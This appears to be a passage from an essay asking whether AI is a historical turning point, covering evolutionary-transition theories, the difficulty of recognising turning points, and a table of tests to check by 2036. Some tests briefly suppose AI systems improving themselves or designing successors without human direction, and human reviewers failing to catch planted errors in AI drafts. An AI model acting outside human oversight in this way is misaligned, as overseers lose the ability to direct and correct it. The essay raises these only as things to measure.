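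Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp argued in *Information in the Biosphere* (2016) that digital technology could cause a comparable transition. Computers copy information with very few errors, can recombine it almost without limit, and spread some of it more widely than the rest. They suggested that digital and biological information might one day compete, or fuse into a kind of superorganism.

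They also compared quantities. People had stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes of digital data by 2014, while all the DNA on Earth holds about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. If digital storage grows at a yearly rate r, it catches up after

t = ln(1.3 × 10³⁷ / 5 × 10²¹) / ln(1 + r)

years. That is about 110 years at 38 per cent a year and 135 years at 30 per cent.

Such growth could hardly last that long. The 30-terabyte hard disks needed to store that much data, at about 700 grams each, would weigh roughly four times as much as the Moon. The totals also count every copy of the same genome or film, so they are a poor measure of what shapes events.

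The psychologist Susan Blackmore makes the bolder claim that a third replicator appears once machines copy, vary and select digital information without people. In Richard Dawkins's sense, a replicator is anything that makes copies of itself or gets others to copy it. In 1976 he proposed that ideas and habits, which he called memes, were a second replicator after genes. The picture loop built by Hintze and colleagues came close to meeting Blackmore's condition, since nobody chose the motifs that survived.

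Biologists have objected to both ideas. In a 1999 review of Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*, Jerry Coyne called the theory of memes tautological because it explains an idea's success only by the idea's ability to succeed. The same objection applies to the theory of a third replicator unless it can predict which texts or images will spread.

Digital information also fails the strictest test for a major transition, because people can still have children without computers. Computers can't reproduce without mines, factories and power stations that people run. Comparing them to viruses, which also depend on their hosts, would not answer this objection, because a virus is a parasite and does not merge with its host into a new whole. A world in which people and machines could reproduce only together would be a closer match.

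Daniel McShea and Carl Simpson argued in 2011 that the list of evolutionary transitions mixes several different kinds of change. If they are right, adding AI to the list would not show how important AI is. The evolutionary comparison, like the idea of machine culture, helps explain how content spreads without anyone intending it, but content can spread that way whether or not history is at a turning point.

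### Whether people at the time could tell

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on what happened later. Whether something is a "turning point" also depends on what happens later.

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested Danto's idea in *Predicting history*, using about two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s. They compared how important each cable seemed at the time with whether historians later chose to publish it. Software trained on such data found some of the cables historians chose, but it missed many others and picked many that historians had ignored.

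People have both underestimated and overestimated the effects of new technology. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines went into service, and did not foresee an industrial revolution. An 1858 editorial about the telegraph predicted the end of old hostilities between nations. When Francis Bacon recognised in 1620 that printing had changed the world, it was already more than 160 years old.

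*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that people who disagree about AI's future often disagree more about how history works than about the technology. It also argues that those who expect a transformation carry a heavy burden of proof, and that their belief creates pressure to get there first. Farrell and Shalizi describe someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's programme of government cuts, who told one of them that dismissing many expert staff would not endanger national security. He expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual tasks, to arrive in 2026 and make most of those staff unnecessary. Belief in a turning point can therefore change institutions even if the prediction is wrong.

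Some observations would strengthen or weaken the case that this is a turning point, though certainty may be impossible. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes several tests, including whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight and whether law, education and labour markets adapt within years or fail within months. The table adds tests relevant to information networks. Harari's deadline at Davos was also ten years away, so 2036 is a natural date to check the results.

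| What to observe by 2036 | Would favour a turning point | Would favour continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Major states let AI systems own property and sue with no person answerable for them. | Every such system has a human or corporate owner who answers for it. |
| Human review | Judges, editors and officials almost never change AI drafts, even when the drafts contain planted errors. | They regularly find the errors and reject the drafts. |
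| Reversal | Institutions that lose access to AI cannot do their work because nobody has the skills. | They return to human work at a moderate cost. |
| Origin of beliefs | Large movements form around ideas that nobody can trace to a human author or promoter. | People turn out to be behind most of them, as with several famous Moltbook posts. |
| AI research | Systems design better successors with no human direction. | Progress still depends on researchers' choices. |
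| Correction | False material spreads faster every year despite audits and labels. | New institutions measurably reduce it. |

The test of human review would need the most care. If officials accept nearly every draft, they may have stopped checking carefully, or the drafts may have become very good. Planting errors in the drafts can reveal which is true, much as airport supervisors test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

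Researchers would also need comparisons to show that AI was the cause. For instance, trust in newspapers was falling in many countries long before chatbots, so a further fall would be weak evidence of AI's effect. Rubin could compare cities with and without a press because printing spread unevenly. Courts, schools and newsrooms are also adopting AI at different speeds, but researchers can use those differences only if they record how the institutions worked beforehand.
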